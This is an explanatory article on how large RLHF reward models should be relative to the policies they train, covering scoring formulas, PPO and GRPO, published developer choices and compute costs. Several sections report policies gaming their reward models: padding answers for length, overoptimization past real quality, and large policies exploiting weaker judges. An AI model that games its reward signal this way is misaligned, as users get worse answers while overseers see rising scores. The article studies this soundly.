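# How large a reward model should be relative to the policy it trains

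## What a reward model does and what its size can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write responses that people prefer. It is used when nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response good. It needs at least two models. The policy is the language model being trained. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a number, and training adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher numbers. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing the InstructGPT models. Developers can now often skip the reward model for maths problems with known answers and programs with tests, because they can check the results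 by rule. For most other requests, they still need a model to score responses.

A reward model is a language model with a small alteration, so developers have to choose its size. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) to score a 175B policy, so the size ratio, reward model parameters divided by policy parameters, was about 0.03.

### One prompt, from preference to policy

Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model is trained on many thousands of such comparisons, each with a prompt,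 a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Labelers can also produce several comparisons at once by ranking more than two responses. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, however, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

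To build the reward model, the developer takes a trained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that outputs a single number. The new layer has one weight for each entry in the model's last internal representation of the text, which is only 4,096 weights for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Nearly all of a reward model's parameters therefore belong to the underlying language model.

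The scores get their meaning from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by giving each item a hidden strength and setting the chance that a judge prefers A to B equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

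P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The exponential of −1.5 is about 0.22, so the predicted chance that a person prefers Ramaphosa is 1/1.22, or 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picked Ramaphosa, this loss is 0.20. Picking Zuma would have made it 1.70 and led to a larger update that moved the two scores towards each other. Only the gap between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 82%. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning, and raw scores from two different reward models can't be meaningfully compared.

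Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has read. Researchers usually check it by measuring static accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed test set where it scores the response people preferred higher than the other. OpenAI's reward models reached about 72% for the labelers whose choices they had trained on and 70% for other labelers, which is roughly how well a second labeler would have predicted those choices.

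Developers then train the policy, which they have usually already fine-tuned on answers written by people. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Over tens of thousands of prompts, a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

A third model, called the reference model, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The developer subtracts from each score a penalty that grows as the policy departs from this copy. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model. If the policy is now 20 times likelier than the frozen copy to write a given response, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, multiplied by a coefficient. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the response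 loses 0.12 from its score. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, measured in nats.

The algorithm also needs an expected score for each prompt, because a 2.0 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets this expectation from a fourth network, the value model or critic, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. PPO reinforces outputs that earn more reward than predicted, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model from the reward model's weights, so the reward model's size also determined the value model's size.

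GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, does not use a value model. As Lambert explains, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides the difference by the spread of scores. A response that scores 2.0 where the group averages 1.2 becomes more likely. The drawback is that GRPO usually samples many more responses per prompt.

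Best-of-n does not train the policy. The developer draws n responses, scores them, and keeps the top one. This also moves the output away from what the policy would ordinarily write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

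The winning answer about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer, politer and more hedged than the other. A single preference label doesn't show which of these qualities made it win. If longer answers tend to win across the dataset, for whatever reason, the reward model will learn to reward length itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces this length bias partly to the annotators, who may unconsciously assume that a long answer is a thorough one.

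A policy trained against such a reward model may at first add useful detail, then add padding that raises the score but leaves the reader worse off. This is overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher reward model score still means a better response. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call the score that the policy trains on the "proxy reward" and the reference score that stands in for the truth the "gold reward". In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rises and then falls as the KL distance grows, along curves regular enough that they could fit formulas to them.

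Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert points out that an overoptimized policy does improve at the proxy, on new prompts as well as the ones it trained on, so the problem is the proxy itself.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward score can come from length alone. They trained policies built on LLaMA 7B with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores only within each bin, where length could hardly vary. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two datasets. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy for getting close to a target length. A panel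 of simulated judges preferred this policy's WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model.

That result needs some caution because the judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. They also rated the responses as still improving, so the experiment showed score and quality diverging but not quality declining. The reward model was also poor, picking the preferred answer on WebGPT only 61.5% of the time. One natural response is to get a better reward model, which many people take to mean a bigger one.

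### More parameters, more computation, more ability

"Bigger" usually refers to parameters. Developers publish parameter counts, or at least used to, and other things being equal, more parameters make a better reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models built from four sizes of the same model family, from 7B to 72B. Accuracy rose with size, and the smaller models put more weight on a response's style than on its overall quality. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2025) also found that larger reward models did better, which they considered unsurprising because the underlying language models were stronger. On that explanation, parameters matter because greater ability tends to come with them.

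Computation per score is a different measure from parameter count. A reward model that outputs a single number processes the prompt and response once, so its computation per score depends on its parameter count and the length of the text. A generative judge writes out its verdict and may reason at length first, so it can use far more computation with the same number of parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench, a test made of hard pairs of responses. The model scored 74.8, 81.9 and 86.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, its score rose from 69.4 to 89.8 on reasoning problems but only from 63.0 to 67.5 on knowledge questions, presumably because thinking for longer does not supply a missing fact.

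Extra computation does not simply make up for having fewer parameters, either. The same paper reports results for 8B and 70B versions of J1, a generative judge, on a test of whether judges can pick out correct answers. Taking the majority verdict of 32 runs raised the 8B version's score from 59.2 to 61.9, while the 70B version scored 72.9 in a single run.

Developers want a reward model with ability at the task being judged, which can differ from what its parameter count or computation would suggest. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models, none above 8B parameters, on 26 million preference pairs filtered through human checking and automatic labelling. Their 1.7B model averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. The smaller model scored higher on five benchmarks but lower on RewardBench and its successor,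 with a wide gap on the latter (68.3 against 76.5). Much of the improvement seems to come from the filtering, since in an earlier version of the experiment, training on 12 million additional unfiltered pairs failed to improve on the team's starting model.

Within one family, larger reward models still scored higher. The versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 70.9 at 0.6B, 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. But an 8B model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same training pairs, averaged 85.8. Switching from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 at 8B therefore added 6.5 points, more than the 4.1 points gained by going from 1.7B to 8B within Qwen3. Malik and colleagues likewise found that some of a reward model's skill comes from the earlier fine-tuning of its starting model.

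| Reward model | Parameters | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open model | 70B | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 |

Other teams have achieved similar results with small models using different methods. *WildReward* (2026) trained 4B and 8B reward models on feedback from real users' conversations, without any annotated pairs, and they beat 70B models on standard benchmarks. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) used a 400-million-parameter architecture that reads text in both directions, and came close to models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety. Models that small still had difficulty judging ordinary conversation. A reward model's ability therefore depends on the task. The Llama-based 8B model from Liu and colleagues beat o3-mini at high effort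 on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, 76.6 to 67.5, but did clearly worse on reasoning.

All of these comparisons measure accuracy on a fixed test set, but a policy in training moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues warn that gains on RewardBench above a score of about 80 often fail to carry over to other benchmarks. A reward model's accuracy may matter more than how that accuracy was achieved. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, and found what they call weak evidence for this.

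A developer with a fixed budget faces two questions. The first is whether to spend more compute on the reward model, through more parameters or more reasoning per score, or on the policy, through more parameters, more responses per prompt or further training. Better preference data competes for the same money. The second is whether a policy will inevitably exploit a reward model weaker than itself, however carefully the developer trains the reward model. Parameters and computation determine the cost, but exploitation depends on what the reward model gets wrong and whether the policy can find those errors, which can't be determined from a size ratio of 0.03.

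## What developers have said about the sizes they chose

DeepMind used a ratio slightly below 0.03 in the same year. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used a 7B reward model to train GopherCite, a 280B policy that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. OpenAI's researchers made the two models the same size in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose methods InstructGPT later followed. Google's researchers also matched the sizes in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared preference labels from people with labels from an AI system.

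Developers then began using larger reward models relative to their policies. Google DeepMind reported a reward model about ten times larger than the policy in *Gemma 2* (2024). NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* used a 72B reward model for 8B and 14B policies, and for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) the company built a judge on a 235B model to train a 30B policy. NVIDIA went back to equal sizes for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has a far larger policy.

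Some of these recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, has 235B parameters, of which 22B are active. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines most of the computation. The ratios below use total parameters. A dash means the developers described their choice without explaining it.

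| System | Year | Policy | Reward model | Ratio | Stated reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarization models | 2020 | 1.3B, 6.7B | Same as policy | 1 | — |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 4.6, 1, 0.03 | Saves compute; 175B reward models trained less stably |
| GopherCite | 2022 | 280B | 7B | 0.025 | — |
| Google's RLAIF experiments | 2023 | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS | 1 | — |
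| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | "An order of magnitude larger" | About 10 | — |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 2025 | 8B, 14B | 72B | 9, 5 | Copes better with unfamiliar responses |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 30B (3B active) | 235B (22B active) | 8 | — |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550B (55B active) | 550B (55B active) | 1 | Large policies exploit smaller or weaker reward models |

Each row shows that a ratio worked well enough for someone to publish the result. It doesn't show that the ratio was the best available, since developers rarely repeat a full training run with a different reward model, or that the policy never exploited the reward model. Developers mostly write reports about models they release, so readers seldom hear about runs that collapsed. Developers also discard bad results within successful projects. Google's RLAIF researchers shortlisted four high-reward checkpoints (saved copies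 of the policy from different points in training), then chose one by its win rate and by reading its output. This is good practice, but it would probably have kept an overoptimized checkpoint out of the published results.

The 2025 and 2026 rows all come from NVIDIA, so they are evidence about one company's practice. Other developers may have disclosed different choices.

### Small reward models for large policies

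OpenAI considered a 175B reward model for InstructGPT but used a single 6B one for all three policies. Ouyang and colleagues report that 175B reward models had the potential to predict the labelers' choices better. However, PPO would have needed more compute, because a 175B reward model and a value model of the same size would have meant running two more 175B networks during training. Training a 175B reward model was also less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model, whereas 6B reward models trained reliably across a wide range of learning rates (the setting for how large each update is).

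OpenAI adds that in preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". This is the most relevant sentence in the paper for anyone choosing a size, but OpenAI published no numbers for the comparison, so readers can't tell how many runs it involved or how large a difference the team could have detected.

The published results show that a 6B reward model could improve a policy 29 times its size. In about 73% of comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175B model that OpenAI had trained only on human-written demonstrations. A policy that had only learned to score well with the reward model would not have done so well with human judges. Labelers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences. But the policy wrote only 256,000 responses during training, with a KL penalty throughout, and a longer run or a weaker penalty might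 have exposed errors in the reward model that this run didn't.

Ouyang and colleagues also kept the reward model and value model fixed in size to make the effect of policy size easier to see. A developer who only wants the best policy doesn't need that comparison. The argument that a smaller reward model saves compute also depends partly on the use of PPO. With GRPO, a larger reward model adds one large network instead of two, and no other network is initialized from its weights. NVIDIA trained both Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron 3 Nano with GRPO, which may help explain why it was willing to use such large reward models.

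GopherCite paired a 7B reward model with a policy 40 times its size. The system sends the user's question to Google Search, and the policy reads the results and writes an answer with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then trained the reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers. Like the raters, the reward model saw only the question, the answer and the quotation. The policy had to find the right passage in up to 4,096 tokens of web text, while the reward model only had to check whether a short quotation supported a short claim. Judging was probably much easier than writing in this case, which may be why a much smaller model could do it.

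Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 50% to 61% on short factual questions, and from 36% to 46% on questions that needed an explanation. Best-of-n did better on the factual questions, reaching 80% by picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The margins of error are around seven points either way because the tests had only 115 and 121 questions.

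Menick and colleagues also let the system reply "I don't know" whenever an answer scored below a threshold. The 7B reward model's scores worked better for this than the probability that the 280B policy gave to its own answer. With the reward model as the filter, the system could attempt 70% of the factual questions and get more than 90% of those right by the raters' standard.

They also used the same reward model to choose among answers from smaller versions of the policy. The 280B version gave the best results, even though it had the lowest ratio of reward model to policy. At least under best-of-64, the benefit of a stronger policy outweighed any increase in answers that the reward model scored too highly. Because the experiment kept the reward model fixed, it can't show how much a 70B or 280B reward model would have helped.

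Some results may be signs of overoptimization. On the explanation questions, the policy trained with reinforcement learning did best when the reward model chose among 16 answers. As the number of candidates grew, raters found fewer of the chosen answers plausible. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model scores too highly. On the factual questions, the same policy scored 75% under best-of-64, while the policy from before reinforcement learning scored 80%. Menick and colleagues suggest other causes for that gap, such as a loss of variety in the policy's answers, and with so few questions it could also be noise.

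A larger reward model would not have fixed GopherCite's failure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted this answer as supported, so a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded it.

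### Equal sizes in early experiments

OpenAI's researchers trained summarization policies of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters, each with a reward model and a value model of the same size. They could have used larger reward models, since they trained seven in a separate test, ranging from 160M to 13B. Each doubling in size added about 1.8 points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, and each doubling of the training data added about 1.1. At that rate, going from 1.3B to 6.7B, a little over two doublings, should add about four points. The gain was similar on news articles, which the reward models had not trained on. The 1.3B model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 66.5%. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so a larger reward model had little room to improve on this measure.

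Making the reward model as large as the policy did not prevent overoptimization. The team deliberately provoked the failure by training a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, loosening the KL penalty each time, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted more gains. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

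The final reward model may have stayed reliable for longer, but it had a measurable bias towards length. The researchers tested whether it preferred summaries that labelers had improved with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate group of people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, after adjusting for length, people still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, so the policy had learned to do more than write longer summaries.

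A reward model and its policy are sometimes the same size simply because developers built both from the same starting model. In the *RLAIF vs. RLHF* experiments, Google's researchers started both from PaLM 2 XS, a small model in the PaLM 2 family. They also found that the reward model trained on human preferences between summaries predicted held-out preferences more accurately when it started from PaLM 2 XS itself than when it started from a version already fine-tuned to write summaries. The two versions were the same size, so the difference came entirely from their earlier training. Size and starting point are therefore separate choices, though developers often make both at once, as Meta did when it started Llama 2's reward models from its chat models.

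### Reward models larger than the policy

Google DeepMind's team gave the size of Gemma 2's reward model only as "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". Gemma 2 came in 2B, 9B and 27B versions, so a single reward model can't have been ten times larger than all three. If each policy had its own, the reward models would have been roughly 20B, 90B and 270B. The team said the new reward model was better suited to conversations with several turns, but did not explain why it was so large or compare it with a smaller one.

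Google probably made this choice because it already had larger models. It trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to imitate the predictions of a larger model, a technique called distillation, and a larger model also wrote most of the example answers for fine-tuning. A large reward model is another way to transfer ability to a small policy. It is needed only during training, so users only have to run the small policy. Gemma 2's 27B version ranked slightly above the 70B version of Llama 3 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. But the team had also changed the training data and averaged several versions of the model, so nobody outside Google can tell how much the reward model contributed.

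NVIDIA based its choice for *Nemotron-Cascade* on a finding that larger reward models coped better as the policy changed during training and wrote responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. The team tested this by training a separate 7B policy with reward models from 7B to 72B. The largest gave the best style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a test made of difficult user requests. With the 7B reward model, the policy's responses grew longer, and its score depended heavily on whether the team adjusted for style. The policy trained with the 72B reward model also scored about three points higher than the one trained with the 7B model on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, even though the reward model wasn't judging mathematics. Results on programming tests differed by less than a point.

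A small reward model was still usable if the developers adjusted the training. In early runs with the 7B reward model, training was stable for only 350 steps, even with a KL penalty. The team then averaged the training loss differently so that long responses counted for less, and squashed the rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one extreme score could not dominate an update. Together these changes extended stable training to 950 steps.

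| Training with the 7B reward model | Stable steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Plus new averaging | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Plus squashed rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The extra 400 steps raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by two points but slightly lowered the adjusted score, so the policy may have gained mainly in style. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and the team trained its final 8B and 14B policies with no KL penalty. For NVIDIA, a larger reward model helped partly because it needed less tuning and allowed the policy to move further from where it started.

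Even with the 72B reward model, the policy's training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the team used only prompts from that dataset. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because they trusted the reward model's scores there less than checks against known answers. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the policy's AIME 2025 score by two points.

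The 8B policy that always reasons before answering became much worse at following exact instructions during this stage, when it was trained with a reward model nine times its size. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66.3 to 45.5, while its ArenaHard score rose from 71.7 to 89.9. The team attributed the drop mainly to an overlap between the training prompts and the kind of prompts in IFEval. They added that the reward model rewarded qualities people like, which can conflict with following an instruction exactly. A later stage of training, which used a program to check whether the policy followed instructions, raised the IFEval score above its earlier level of 66.3.

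The Nemotron-Cascade researchers thought that a large generative judge might handle such instructions better, and other teams at NVIDIA were already using one. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open model from Alibaba, to compare two responses. The judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the Nano policy has 30B parameters with 3B active, so the judge is about eight times as large by total parameters and seven times by active ones. The gap in computation is even wider because the judge generates its reasoning before each verdict.

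NVIDIA explained why it chose a generative judge, but not why it chose one with 235B parameters. Its researchers cited evidence that generative reward models generalize better than those that output a single number, which reduces the risk of a policy exploiting them. They did not report results for a smaller generative judge, so their choice doesn't show whether size or written reasoning mattered more. NVIDIA started from the same Qwen model to build the judge in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and also trained it to apply written principles so that it could guide the policy on topics such as safety.

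*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same 235B judge, which reasons before it scores, in place of the first version's 72B reward model. The larger judge evidently did not control response length by itself. The team still adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for concise answers of good quality, because responses would otherwise have quickly grown longer.

### Equal sizes again at 550B

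NVIDIA's researchers built a new judge on the supervised fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, instead of using the Qwen-based judge, which would have had less than half as many total parameters. They had noticed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Generative judges that reason had helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained, so the team increased both the size of the judge and the amount of training data.

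Among these developers, NVIDIA comes closest to saying that a reward model has to keep up with its policy, but it gave no figures in support. The phrase "smaller or less capable" also covers two problems, size and ability. Because NVIDIA changed the judge's size and training data together, even a measured improvement would not have shown which change was responsible.

OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the two companies trained under different conditions. OpenAI ran one fairly short stage of reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty. NVIDIA put Ultra's chat policy through several rounds. After each one, the team tested the policy on internal benchmarks, identified its weaknesses and collected new data to address them. More rounds give a policy more opportunities to find errors in the judge, although testing between rounds also gives developers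 more chances to notice when it does. The chat policy was one of more than ten specialised "teachers", and NVIDIA then trained the released model to match their token-by-token predictions.

NVIDIA's judge more than doubled in size from Nano to Ultra, but the policy grew much faster, so the ratio of judge size to policy size was 8 for Nano and 1 for Ultra. Keeping the ratio at 8 would have required a judge with more than four trillion parameters. NVIDIA still used judges far smaller than Ultra for some tasks. To select worked mathematics solutions for training, it had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compare each one with a reference answer, which is much easier than deciding which of two open-ended replies is better.

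## What a larger reward model costs

Whether a developer has enough compute for a reward model as large as its policy depends heavily on the training algorithm. Parameter counts and the approximations in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) are enough for a rough estimate of the compute needed. When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes about 4N operations, so a training step takes about 6N per token in total. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters.

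### Operations per token

In reinforcement learning, a policy with N parameters takes 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to learn from it. The reference model, which is the same size, takes another 2N to calculate the KL penalty. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this total of 10N for GRPO, or 12N if the developer runs a separate pass to record the policy's probabilities before each update.

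A reward model that outputs a single number only has to process the response, which takes 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the model's own parameter count. A value model takes 8N because it has to make predictions and also be trained.

For InstructGPT's 175B policy, 10N is 1,750 billion operations per token. The 6B reward model added 12 billion and the 6B value model 48 billion, for a total of 1,810 billion. If both had been 175B, they would have added 350 billion and 1,400 billion, bringing the total to 3,500 billion. Four-fifths of that increase would have come from the value model. With GRPO, which has no value model, a 175B reward model adds only 350 billion, or 20% of the policy's compute.

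The same arithmetic works for any ratio of reward model size to policy size. Under PPO, a reward model and a value model that are each the size of the policy together use 10N of compute, as much as the policy. A ratio of 1 therefore doubles the training compute, and a ratio of 10 multiplies it by 11. Under GRPO, a ratio of 1 adds 20% and a ratio of 10 triples the compute.

So part of OpenAI's 2022 case for a small reward model no longer applies to developers who use GRPO. Many do, but Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that some recent reasoning systems have gone back to PPO because a value model credits individual tokens more precisely.

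GRPO also loses some of the saving because it samples more responses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the typical group size as 64 or more per prompt, though some recent experiments use only eight. With a 175B policy and reward model, GRPO uses more operations than PPO if it needs more than about 1.7 times as many tokens. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that the best number of responses per problem rises with the budget before levelling off. They used a simple rule to score responses, so extra responses took almost no compute to score. Scoring each one with a large reward model would take more.

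For InstructGPT, the saving in operations was probably smaller than the per-token figures suggest. OpenAI reported that training the 175B policy took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations). The policy wrote 256,000 responses of at most 1,000 tokens each. At 1,810 billion operations per token, these account for at most about 5 petaflop/s-days. Most of the rest probably went on ordinary pretraining text, which OpenAI mixed in at eight examples per response to stop the policy from getting worse at other tasks. If each example was about 2,000 tokens long, this text would account for roughly 50 petaflop/s-days.

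On these figures, using 175B reward and value models would have added at most 5 petaflop/s-days to the 60, or 10 if every prompt had also been as long as OpenAI allowed. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a developer with enough compute for that could also have supplied the extra.

The estimate leaves out several other uses of compute. All the models have to process the prompt as well as the response. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text, also takes more compute as the text gets longer. It adds less than 2% to a forward pass at InstructGPT's 2,000-token limit, but about 38% for a typical 3B model that is 16,000 tokens into a response.

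Developers also have to train the reward model. OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses each. The total number of responses was between half and slightly more than the number the policy later wrote. Since training takes three times as many operations per token as scoring, training a 175B reward model would probably have taken more operations than using it for the whole run. A developer can avoid repeating this training by using one reward model for several policies, as OpenAI did with its 6B model.

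### Memory and time

A value model takes even more memory because it is trained. A frozen model takes two bytes per parameter to store its weights at 16-bit precision. A model in training also needs a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to change it), a more precise copy of the weights, and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. With OpenAI's precision settings, this comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the intermediate results stored for the backward pass.

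A frozen 175B reward model therefore takes 350 gigabytes, which fits on five GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A 175B value model takes 2,800 gigabytes and needs 35 of the same GPUs. The totals below include the policy and the reference model.

| Setup for a 175B policy | Operations per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 6B reward and value models | 1,810 billion | 3,260 GB |
| PPO, 175B reward and value models | 3,500 billion | 6,300 GB |
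| GRPO, 6B reward model | 1,760 billion | 3,160 GB |
| GRPO, 175B reward model | 2,100 billion | 3,500 GB |

When all four networks have 175B parameters, dropping the value model, as GRPO does, saves 44% of the memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly estimates that GRPO saves close to half. Besta and colleagues think memory is largely why developers of reasoning models often choose GRPO.

Memory depends on total parameters, so NVIDIA's 235B judge for Nemotron 3 Nano would take 470 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, about as much as the 30B policy takes during training.

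Operation counts also predict running time poorly. A policy generates one token at a time and loads its weights from memory for each one, so the GPU is idle much of the time while data loads. A reward model reads all the tokens of a finished response at once, which uses the hardware far more efficiently.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu et al., 2024) reports how long each stage of PPO took with a 70B policy on 32 GPUs. The table compares these times with the operation counts, assuming all four networks were 70B.

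| Stage | Share of operations | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 10% | 50% |
| Running the reference, reward and value models on them | 30% | 7% |
| Training the policy and value model | 60% | 40% |

The reward model accounted for only part of that 7%, but it had four GPUs to itself, an eighth of the total, and they were presumably idle for most of the run. Hu and colleagues note that developers can avoid some of this waste by putting two models on the same GPUs, or by moving a model out of GPU memory when it isn't needed. A frozen reward model is easier to move than a value model, which also has to be trained.

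As responses get longer, generation takes up even more of the run. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take up to 70% of the computing resources when responses can reach 16,000 tokens. In such a run, a larger reward model that outputs a single number might add little to training time, if the developer has enough memory for it.

### Judges that write before they score

A thinking judge loses this advantage because it also has to write one token at a time. It performs 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, and it may read the same response more than once. For example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) had judges compare pairs of stories in both orders, since a judge may favour the story it reads first.

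Suppose the prompt is 100 tokens and each of the two stories is 500. A reward model that outputs a number reads the prompt with each story, for a total of 1,200 tokens. An answer-only judge reads the prompt and both stories twice, or 2,200 tokens, and writes almost nothing. A thinking judge reads the same 2,200 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, for a total of 4,200 tokens, 3.5 times as many as the reward model that outputs a number.

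The difference in price is larger because writing tokens is slower than reading them. *SeekJudge* (2026) lists public prices of $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written for a model of 8B to 9B parameters. At those prices, scoring a million pairs would cost about $48 with the model that outputs a number, $88 with the answer-only judge and $488 with the thinking judge.

Comparing responses in pairs can multiply the computation again. A GRPO group of eight responses needs eight scores when each response is scored individually, but it contains 28 pairs. A thinking judge that compared every pair in both orders would need about 25 times as many operations as a model that scored each response once. Developers can save money by comparing fewer pairs or generating less reasoning. Raychev and colleagues found that a majority vote over several verdicts made their thinking judges slightly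 more accurate, but they used only one verdict per order when training policies, to limit computation.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, running the judge probably took more compute than training the policy. The policy has 3B active parameters, so generation, learning and the reference pass would take about 30 billion operations per token. The judge has 22B active parameters, so it would need 44 billion operations to read that token once, plus more to write any reasoning.

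Published compute figures can leave out the judge. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* trained a 3B policy on scores from Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model that is almost certainly far larger. The paper puts the GRPO run at 4.4 × 10^17 operations, but that figure excludes the judge, and no record was kept of what the judge's calls cost.

### A cost that ends with training

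A developer usually stops paying for a reward model when training ends, whereas a larger policy costs more to train and more each time someone uses it.

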